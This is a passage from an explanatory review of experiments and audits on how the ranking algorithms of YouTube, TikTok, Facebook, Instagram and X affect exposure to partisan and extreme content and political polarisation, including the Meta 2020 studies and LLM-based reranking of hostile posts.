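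In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem with automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, most of whom watched far-right channels, and gave each history to four bots. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot's tastes. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three each followed a fixed rule. One chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, one chose a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

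On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The researchers found no sign that the videos became more extreme as viewing went on.

Other audits have reached gloomier conclusions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which Haroon and others used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos. The gloomier and the more reassuring findings can both be right because they rest on different comparisons. If half the recommended videos are partisan, the list is more one-sided than a balanced list but less one-sided than the choices of a viewer who would pick partisan videos 80 per cent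 of the time.

A bot that picks videos at random also doesn't choose like a person. If two of the thirty videos in a sidebar are extreme, the bot will usually miss them, but a viewer interested in extreme videos will pick them first. The recommendations can therefore be moderate on average and still include what that viewer wants.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then tested what happens when someone's taste changes by switching bots with a far-right history to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. These results all describe YouTube on desktop computers after 2019, when the company changed its system to recommend less borderline material. Nobody can now run the same test on the older system that Tufekci criticised.

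In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. Most viewers of extremist channels had expressed strong resentment towards women or Black people in earlier surveys. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Among people who did not subscribe to any such channel, 3 per cent watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

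The 3 per cent figure covers "alternative" channels as well as extremist ones, and the most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's, which many people would not call a rabbit hole. Still, 3 per cent of YouTube's more than 250 million users in the United States would be over seven million people. The data also start too late to show how subscribers first found the channels, and some may have followed a recommendation years earlier.

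Liu and colleagues tested the effect of recommendations more directly, by changing them. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from a list of four, up to five videos in all. Some people received balanced lists, with two videos on the same side as the video they had just watched and two on the other, while the rest received lists with three on the same side and one on the other.

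The slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Participants' preference for their own side added only 4 to 5 points compared with picking at random. In this setting, changing one video in four affected what people watched more than their own taste did. The other YouTube studies suggest that YouTube's actual recommendations after 2019 were not very slanted, but they do not prove that recommendations hardly matter.

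The slanted lists had much less effect on opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were both in the same minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme moved opinions no more than videos that stayed at the same level. Participants in the main experiments watched for about 23 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing. The researchers also could not rule out larger effects in a small, susceptible group.

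### Feeds that do not depend on following

The four steps suit a platform where people choose their sources and then choose among what those sources post. TikTok plays one recommended video after another, and a user influences the next one mainly by how she responds to the last. Older platforms have moved in the same direction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that about half the candidate posts for a user's feed in X's 2023 software came from accounts the user did not follow. Facebook has also added recommended posts from outside the user's network. The figures from 2014 are a poor guide to these feeds because friends no longer limit what a user can see.

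In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 tests with automated accounts between April and November 2024. Partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Both kinds received more videos from their own side than accounts with no political history did. But Republican accounts received about 11.8 per cent more own-side videos than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos from the other side.

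Popularity doesn't seem to explain TikTok's tilt towards Republicans. The researchers simulated 48 rankings based on measures such as likes, shares, comments and followers. All leaned less towards Republicans than TikTok's recommendations did, and most leaned towards Democrats. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23 per cent of the total, but found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the others. The audit of X with AI agents found a similar tilt.

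Ibrahim and colleagues report that partisan accounts received more content from their own side over time. The researchers set up new accounts every week, so the increase was from one batch of accounts to the next as the election approached, and it does not show that any one account's feed became more one-sided. Over an account's week, political recommendations jumped after the day of training and then declined, although they stayed well above the level for untrained accounts. A real user who lingered on political videos would have continued the training.

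### A small audience for extreme material

Averages are a poor measure of exposure to extreme material because a few people see most of it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review, reports that 6.3 per cent of YouTube users in late 2020 accounted for 79.8 per cent of the exposure to extremist channels. If 1,000 users saw 1,000 such videos, the average would be one each, but 63 people would have seen about 13 each and the other 937 would have seen about one for every five people.

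Large totals can mislead. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but these posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their feeds, or one item in 25,000.

Budak and colleagues argue that user demand contributes more than algorithms to exposure to false and extreme content. In one browsing dataset they cite, 41 per cent of views of far-right YouTube videos came after a link from another site, and 36 per cent directly after another YouTube video. When Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they found it elsewhere.

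The review is not fully independent of the YouTube studies, because Nyhan also co-wrote the study of subscribers and Duncan Watts, another of the reviewers, co-wrote the study with bots. The review's conclusions apply to false and extreme content, not to ordinary partisan news. González-Bailón and colleagues found high segregation in political news across the whole American Facebook audience, so one-sided news is not confined to a fringe. Even a small audience can be dangerous, and Budak and colleagues want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

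Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Budak and colleagues cite data from 2017 to 2021 in which untrustworthy websites made up between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent of web traffic on average across the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They expect higher figures in countries with few reliable news outlets and little moderation, but they have few measurements from those countries to test this. In 2020, only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false or misleading content went on material from outside the United States.

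### Avoidance, and the loop between choice and ranking

The Facebook data from 2014 do not suggest that most people avoid stories from the other side. Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96 per cent saw a story from the other side in their feed and 54 per cent clicked on one, while 87 per cent clicked on a story from their own side. The difference in clicks may reflect either avoidance of disagreement or a search for agreement. In a follow-up post, the researchers listed active avoidance among the questions that still needed an experiment. The small preference in Liu and colleagues' experiments is ambiguous for the same reason. Most people seem to lean mildly towards their own side, and a few seek out extreme material, but neither habit proves that they are avoiding unwelcome facts.

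Dividing responsibility between users and software is harder still, because each responds to the other. Suppose a user is 10 per cent more likely to click on a post from her own side than on one from the other side. Her feed starts evenly split, and each week the software matches the mix of posts to her clicks from the week before. In the first week, 52 per cent of her clicks go to her own side, so 52 per cent of the posts in her next feed come from that side. After ten such adjustments, her own side accounts for 72 per cent of the posts in her feed and 74 per cent of her clicks.

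The full shift required both her slight preference and the software's copying of her clicks. Without the preference, the feed would have stayed at 50 per cent, and without the copying, her clicks would have stayed at 52 per cent. But a researcher who began observing only after the shift, and knew that the available posts were evenly split, would attribute 22 points to ranking and 2 to choice.

Real feeds do not seem to escalate like this, at least over short periods. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots did not drift towards the extremes over 60 videos, and political recommendations to the TikTok accounts declined during the week. But the bots used the histories of people who had already seen YouTube's recommendations, so the researchers' measure of viewers' preferences may include the effects of earlier recommendations. Randomly assigning people different rankings breaks the loop from that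 day on, although participants still have the friends, subscriptions and habits they acquired under the old ranking.

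## What happens when a ranking algorithm is switched on or off

Researchers have randomly assigned large numbers of people to ranked or chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X. During the 2020 US election, Facebook and Instagram users who spent three months on a chronological feed used the platforms less and saw different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In an experiment on X in 2023, switching the ranking off also changed little, but switching it on moved people's opinions on current issues to the right. Neither experiment found an effect on how much people disliked the other party.

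### The Meta 2020 project

The Facebook and Instagram experiment came from a partnership between Meta, which owns both platforms, and outside academics. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics.

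Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. But Meta and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, Meta's staff wrote the code that first processed the platform's records, and the academics then reviewed that code. Nine of the academics who signed the 2024 paper, including Stroud and Tucker, declared past or present links with Meta, such as research grants, fees or shares.

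The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the collaboration. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and transparent, but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The academics could check how Meta's staff analysed an experiment, but they depended on the company to tell them what else it was doing to the feed at the time, which later caused problems.

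### Three months of newest-first

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly gave some users a chronological feed and left the others on the platform's own ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

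People used the chronological feed less. The volunteers were heavy users to begin with. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there, and some of that time went to competitors. Iyer gives increases of about 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study.

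Facebook's chronological feed contained almost half as much uncivil content as its ranked feed, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and more political content. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1 per cent of the chronological feed and 53.7 per cent of the ranked feed. Cross-cutting sources supplied 18.7 per cent and 20.7 per cent. Like-minded sources therefore supplied about 2.6 times as much content as cross-cutting ones in both feeds. The ranking favoured both kinds of partisan source over moderate or mixed ones, but it barely changed the balance between the two.

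None of this had a detectable effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge. The sample was large enough to detect a change of roughly 0.03 SD in affective polarisation, which is about how much it rises in the US in an average year and a half. The result is good evidence against a large, quick benefit from switching the ranking off, but a small one could have gone undetected.

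The lack of effect has several possible explanations. Three months may be too short. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. Some of the changes may also have cancelled out, if seeing less abuse made participants warmer towards the other side and seeing more untrustworthy content made them cooler.

The experiment's baseline, a chronological feed, also has faults. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* pointed out that it does not penalise people who post constantly, and that it mixes comments from friends with every post from every group the user has joined.

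Two experiments from the project changed the ranked feed instead of replacing it. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. The other experiment removed all reshared posts. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation, although people who saw no reshares knew less about the news. Nyhan and colleagues found that political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw from like-minded sources, so even a large change to the feed may have changed people's political reading only slightly.

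### Facebook's emergency changes

While the experiment was running, Meta made 63 of its "break-glass" changes, which were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report them. In a letter to *Science* in September 2024 (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the control group had therefore not been using Facebook's normal ranking for the whole experiment.

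Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track how often people saw links to trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets over about a year. They found that the untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by around 24 per cent in the period from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021. They argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues attributed to ranking.

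Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout, it would have been about 78 without them. By this rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but by 22 per cent instead of 41.

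The 22 per cent figure is only a guide. It is too low because the drop overlapped with little more than half of the experiment. On the other hand, a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the drop. The two groups also used different definitions. Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post from an account with two or more reports against it.

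Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had compared Facebook's usual ranking with another alternative. This is a fair answer to questions about other feeds they could have tested, but it doesn't address the objection that the usual ranking itself changed partway through the study.

The objection is strongest for misinformation, where Bagchi and colleagues have data. They suggest that it may also apply to other results, because people who see more misinformation may also see more partisan news. If Facebook's ordinary ranking was more harmful than the emergency version, switching it off might have changed attitudes more. But the data cover views of news links and not people's opinions, so the researchers cannot test this.

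No one else can at present either, because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. The researchers had to register their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, which also discusses the emergency changes, criticises partnerships of this kind for letting the company control how data is collected and prepared.

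### Two experiments on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without depending on X. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them a few dollars to keep to one feed for seven weeks. They could do this because X lets users switch between the For You and Following feeds. Working independently meant a smaller sample and less control. About 85 per cent of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

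Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 (about 76 per cent) had been using For You before the experiment and 1,206 (about 24 per cent) had been using Following. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to one feed or the other, so they could measure the effect of switching the ranking on for people who began on Following and switching it off for those who began on For You.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican policy priorities (%) | Trump investigations unacceptable (%) | Anti-Zelensky sentiment (%) |
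|---|---|---|---|
| Following, then Following | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Following, then For You | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| For You, then For You | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| For You, then Following | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

People who switched the ranking on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

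These estimates are imprecise because each of the two groups compared had only about 600 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and from 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. The researchers asked about these issues only at the end, so they could compare the groups but not track changes in each person's opinion. To avoid selecting chance results from a long questionnaire, they combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

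Switching the ranking off moved the same index by only 0.017 SD, and if anything in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the part that switched the ranking on, so it would almost certainly have detected an equal and opposite effect.

Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on a combined measure of party identity and affective polarisation (the estimate for switching it on was −0.004 SD). The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, a feed could increase issue polarisation by moving one party's supporters further from the other's, without making them like each other any less.

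The rightward shift may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever engages people. He says that happened to be conservative content in this setting, and that the ranking could favour other politics elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues think the owner's preferences may also matter. They cite an earlier study, which found that Twitter's ranked feed, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

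### How an effect could outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after the ranking is switched off. To see what the ranking promotes, they had several hundred participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked feed (For You) and the chronological feed (Following). Political activists wrote 27.3 per cent of the posts in the ranked feed, compared with 21.5 per cent in the chronological one. News outlets wrote 11.3 per cent of the ranked posts and 26.7 per cent of the chronological ones. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the liberal share differed less, at 33 and 32 per cent.

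Some users then followed the accounts they had discovered this way. At the end of the experiment, 11.7 per cent of the people who had moved to For You followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had stayed on Following. The For You group also followed more political activists, and the entire increase came from conservative activists. The researchers found no change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed.

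These new follows would still affect what people saw if they turned the ranking off. The researchers checked this by examining participants' Following feeds at the end of the study, including the feeds of people who had been using For You. Among participants who had started on Following, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on For You than for those who had stayed on Following.

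In the other half of the experiment, people who moved from For You to Following did not noticeably change the kinds of accounts they followed. They lost the ranking but kept whatever list of accounts they had built up while using it, possibly over years.

Gauthier and colleagues have direct evidence for each of these steps, but not for the claim that the new follows keep opinions in place. Switching to For You led only about four in a hundred people to follow a conservative account who would otherwise have followed none, an estimate based on the 556 people in that half of the experiment who shared their usernames. Some others who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. Still, new follows probably can't explain the whole change in opinion, and much of it may have come from posts that For You showed people from accounts they didn't follow.

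Opinions may also last without reinforcement from the feed. Someone who came to distrust Zelensky in July may still distrust him in September, even if she no longer sees activists' posts. Switching off the ranking would then have no effect on her opinion, whether or not she had followed anyone new. The researchers never switched the ranking on and then off again for the same people, so they could not separate the effect of lasting follows from that of lasting opinions.

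### The people who had chosen the chronological feed

Another explanation does not require a lasting effect. Everyone who showed an effect of switching the ranking on had previously rejected X's default feed, For You. These people may react unusually strongly to it, while the ranking may never have had much influence on the other 76 per cent. If so, switching it off would change nothing for that majority because there would be no effect to undo.

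The people who began on Following were on average about a year and a half older than those who began on For You. They were also more likely to be white (82 per cent compared with 77) and to have a college education (63 per cent compared with 56). They used X more often and relied on it more for serious news.

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain the result. They reweighted the participants so that each group matched the other's characteristics, and got similar results. They also used the characteristics to predict how likely each person was to have chosen Following, and found that the effects did not vary significantly with this likelihood. The effects would be expected to vary if people inclined to choose Following were unusually sensitive to a change of feed.

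These tests cannot account for traits that the survey did not record. For example, people who want more control over what they read may both avoid For You and respond differently when paid to use it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cannot rule it out.

The final opinions in the table give some support to a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to For You held very similar opinions to people who had used it all along. Their average for Republican priorities was 42.5 per cent, against 43.3 for the established users, and anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9 per cent, against 41.0. If For You had never influenced its established users, this similarity would be a coincidence. That is possible, because the two groups might have held different opinions even if neither had ever seen a ranked feed.

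A lasting effect seems the more likely explanation, but a better test would randomly assign feeds to people opening their first account, who follow nobody yet. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions that the experiment cannot show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer.

The Facebook participants in 2020 had already been using a ranked feed, so if its effects last, removing it for three months would not show what it had already done to them. Lasting effects would not explain why affective polarisation stayed the same, because switching the ranking on did not increase it on X either. A few weeks can be long enough to change it, since an experiment that reduced hostile posts in people's X feeds did so.

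### Leaving the platform altogether

People who turn off the ranking still see posts from the accounts they follow, unless they leave the platform altogether. If the effects last because of the accounts people follow, leaving should change political opinions more than switching to a chronological feed does. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why experiments in which people leave Facebook have found some political effects.

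The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow led two such experiments. In the first, published with two colleagues in 2020, they paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarisation by 0.06, though the second drop could have been chance. The study's broader polarisation index also fell, partly because it included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which is more a measure of exposure than of opinion.

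In the second experiment, which was part of the Meta project, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. In those weeks, 15 to 20 per cent of the people with the larger offer used the platform on a typical day, compared with nearly 90 per cent of the others.

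This time Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect on either kind of polarisation. The estimate for affective polarisation was a fall of about 0.03 SD for each platform. The Facebook estimate would have just passed the usual significance test on its own, but the researchers were testing many outcomes and had set a stricter standard to limit false positives. For issue polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. They suggest that political news from other sources may have outweighed Facebook's influence in a presidential election, or that the two studies asked about different issues.

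Leaving Facebook made participants worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.10 SD. For example, they were less likely to know that the authorities had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting misinformation, such as the claim that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, but that improvement of 0.04 SD did not meet the stricter standard. The loss of news knowledge is modest compared with the gap between college graduates and other participants, which was 0.54 SD on the same questions.

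People who left Facebook did little to replace it with other news sources. Among participants who let the researchers track their phone use, those who stayed on Facebook spent about 43 minutes a day in its app. Those who left spent about ten more minutes a day on other social apps and only one more on news apps. They also reported getting slightly less political information from television and online news, perhaps because Facebook had been directing them to those sources.

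Leaving Facebook reduced net support for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, a small effect that could matter in a close election. It also fell just short of the stricter standard. The effect is in the same direction as the X result, and Gauthier and colleagues treat it as consistent with theirs, but it supports their result only weakly. If leaving Facebook cut people off from accounts that had been shaping their opinions, issue polarisation or opinions of Trump might also have changed, but neither did measurably.

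These experiments give a rough idea of what ranking alone could do. If leaving Facebook for five weeks reduces affective polarisation by about 0.03 SD, as the central estimates suggest, changing the order of posts over a similar period would probably do less. It could do more, though, because leaving removes friends, useful news and hostile arguments together, and the effects may offset each other, whereas a new ranking can remove the hostile arguments and keep the rest.

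### Everyone at once, and over years

Like Stray and colleagues' study, these experiments changed the feeds of only some users. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook experiment could not measure how ranking changes what people choose to post. For example, political parties told Facebook that they were posting more attacks after its 2018 ranking change. A participant on a chronological feed in 2020 could still see such attacks.

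Suppose that ranked feeds encourage politicians to write angrier posts, and that newspapers and television report them. As an invented example, this might increase everyone's dislike of the other party by 5 degrees on the feeling thermometer, whichever feed they use, and reading a ranked feed might add 1 degree more. An experiment that switches off ranking for a few thousand people would find an effect of 1 degree, because the other 5 degrees are present in both groups.

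The total effect could also be smaller than the experiments suggest. If everyone left Facebook, partisan cable channels might gain viewers, or people might build the same angry communities elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues note that closing a platform could change how people get information and what the media cover, but they could not tell in which direction.

Slow effects are just as hard to measure. Allcott and colleagues' confidence interval for Facebook's effect on affective polarisation extends about 0.03 SD either side of the estimate. They put the average American increase since 1978 at 0.021 SD a year. If Facebook had caused that entire increase, and leaving it reversed the process at the same speed, five weeks away would reduce affective polarisation by only 0.002 SD. The researchers would have needed more than 200 times as many participants to detect a change that small. The increase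 began about 25 years before Facebook existed, so Facebook cannot have caused all of it, and its true effect over five weeks could be smaller still.

But effects do not have to build up evenly. On X, people who switched to For You came to match its established users on the opinions in the table within seven weeks, and a short experiment can detect an effect that quick. Switching people between a platform's own ranking and a chronological feed has not shown such a quick effect on affective polarisation, so any large effect of ranking on it would have to build up slowly or affect people on both feeds.

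## Whether opposing views or hostile posts change feelings

Feeds might drive people apart by not showing them opposing views. A liberal who never hears a conservative's reasons may decide that conservatives have none, and showing her more conservative posts should then help. But feeds might also drive people apart by showing them the other side mainly through hostile posts, either from conservatives who insult liberals or from liberals who call conservatives traitors. If so, more posts like these would make her angrier, and a feed would help by showing her less hostility from either side.

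*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, concludes that echo chambers are smaller online than offline, so people meet more disagreement online than elsewhere. Lack of contact with opposing views therefore doesn't easily explain the polarisation that people blame on social media. A feed that showed more opposing views might still improve on today's feeds, and researchers have tested this by adding sources from the other side and by removing sources from the user's own side.

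### A month of the other side's tweets

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in October 2017, all of whom used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets, including one about which animal appeared in a picture that the bot had posted twice a day and then deleted.

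Participants rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the experiment. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative than Republicans who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. The method in effect divides the average shift among all 316 Republicans who received the offer by the share counted as fully compliant, which was only one in six, so a small average becomes a large estimate. The 0.12 figure is safer because the larger estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on the other Republicans. Many of them had followed the bot and answered some of the questions, so the tweets could have affected them too.

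The experiment does not show why Republicans moved right. Bail and colleagues suggest that they may have been reacting against elites, since politicians and commentators are more polarised than ordinary voters. They also could not rule out that seeing more politics of any kind had this effect, or that Republicans were responding to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted. The main outcome was opinion on policy, so a Republican who moved right on immigration may not have come to like Democrats any less.

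### Opposing news outlets, and fewer friendly ones

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets' pages, randomly varying which outlets they were offered and leaving them free to choose what to read. The outlets that appeared in people's feeds substantially changed which news sites they visited. People who saw news from the other side's outlets became less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed people's political opinions.

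Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if the outlet opposed their views. The Association's summary contrasts this with cable television, where a provider does not cut Fox News programmes for liberals who also watch MSNBC. Levy concludes that algorithms may increase polarisation by limiting exposure to opposing news, which is the strongest experimental support for the first explanation.

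In 2020, Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in attitudes. If the users began with the same mix as the people on the ranked feed in the project's chronological-feed experiment, like-minded sources would have fallen from about 54 per cent of what they saw to about 36 per cent, still well above the 21 per cent that came from opposing sources at the start.

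Bail and Levy are often cited for findings about different kinds of polarisation. Researchers cite Bail and colleagues' finding of a change in opinions on policy as evidence that opposing views increase polarisation, and Levy's finding of a change in feelings about the other party as evidence that they reduce it. Opinions and feelings can change independently. For example, a person can become friendlier towards Democrats while holding the same views on tax. Opinions were the only outcome that both studies measured, and Bail and colleagues found a small shift among Republicans while Levy found no detectable shift.

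The studies also used different material. In one, people were paid to read two dozen messages a day from the other side's politicians and campaigners. In another, they agreed to follow a newspaper, which also reports floods and court cases and is easy to ignore. Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources, which doesn't necessarily introduce people to opponents worth listening to. So all three results can be right. Together they suggest that contact with the other side can improve feelings but doesn't do so reliably, and that much depends on what people encounter.

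### Moving hostile posts up and down

Until recently, nobody could identify hostile posts quickly enough to change a live feed. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned survey measures of antidemocratic attitudes into instructions for a language model to score posts. The model's scores matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters' scores matched each other. Ranking a fixed set of posts by the model's scores reduced animosity in the laboratory.

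Piccardi and colleagues, an overlapping team, took the method to people's own feeds on X in the summer of 2024. The language model, GPT-3.5, looked for eight things in each political post:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for violence against opponents
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
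- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. A post that called the other party's voters crooks, demanded prison for its leaders and condemned anyone who worked with them would probably count, but a joke about a senator's haircut would not.

The 1,256 people who finished the study had installed a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared on screen. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it reordered the For You feed for some participants and left it unchanged for a control group. One experiment, with 727 people, tested reducing hostile content, and a separate one, with 529, tested increasing it.

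In the first experiment, the extension multiplied a hostile post's position in the feed by its score and by ten, then moved the post down that many places. A post in third place with five of the eight attitudes would drop 150 places, and the average participant viewed 158 posts a day. Participants could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern University that the team was wary of concerns about censorship. In the second experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning.

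Before the changes, 32 per cent of the posts people viewed were political and about a third of those were hostile, so hostile political posts made up roughly a tenth of what they saw. The first experiment cut exposure to these posts by 91 per cent compared with the control group, and the second raised it by 23 per cent.

On the day after the study ended, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did. Those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Each interval only just excludes zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the team had predicted. Combining the results as two measurements of the same effect gives an estimate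 of about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that one experiment changed exposure four times as much as the other. This may be partly because the inserted posts came from the 100 most hostile available, so each was more hostile than the typical post that the first experiment moved down. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ a good deal.

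The inserted posts matched participants' own politics, which changes how to read the second explanation. Democrats in that group mostly saw more posts by people who disliked Republicans, rather than more attacks on Democrats, yet their feelings about Republicans still grew colder. So hostile "contact" need not involve meeting an opponent, and hearing one's own side describe opponents may be enough. The first experiment moved hostile posts down whichever side they came from, so it cannot show whether posts from one's own side or from the other side do more damage.

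Some kinds of hostile post seemed to affect feelings more than others. People whose feeds had more posts expressing dislike of opponents, opposition to cooperation or rejection of inconvenient facts felt colder towards opponents by the end of the study. These attitudes are more ordinary than support for violence. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary each kind of post separately.

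### Anger, sadness and less politics

The extension also placed short surveys in the feed, styled as posts with a yellow background. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less of the hostile content reported 5.05 points less anger and 3.68 points less sadness. Those who saw more of it reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

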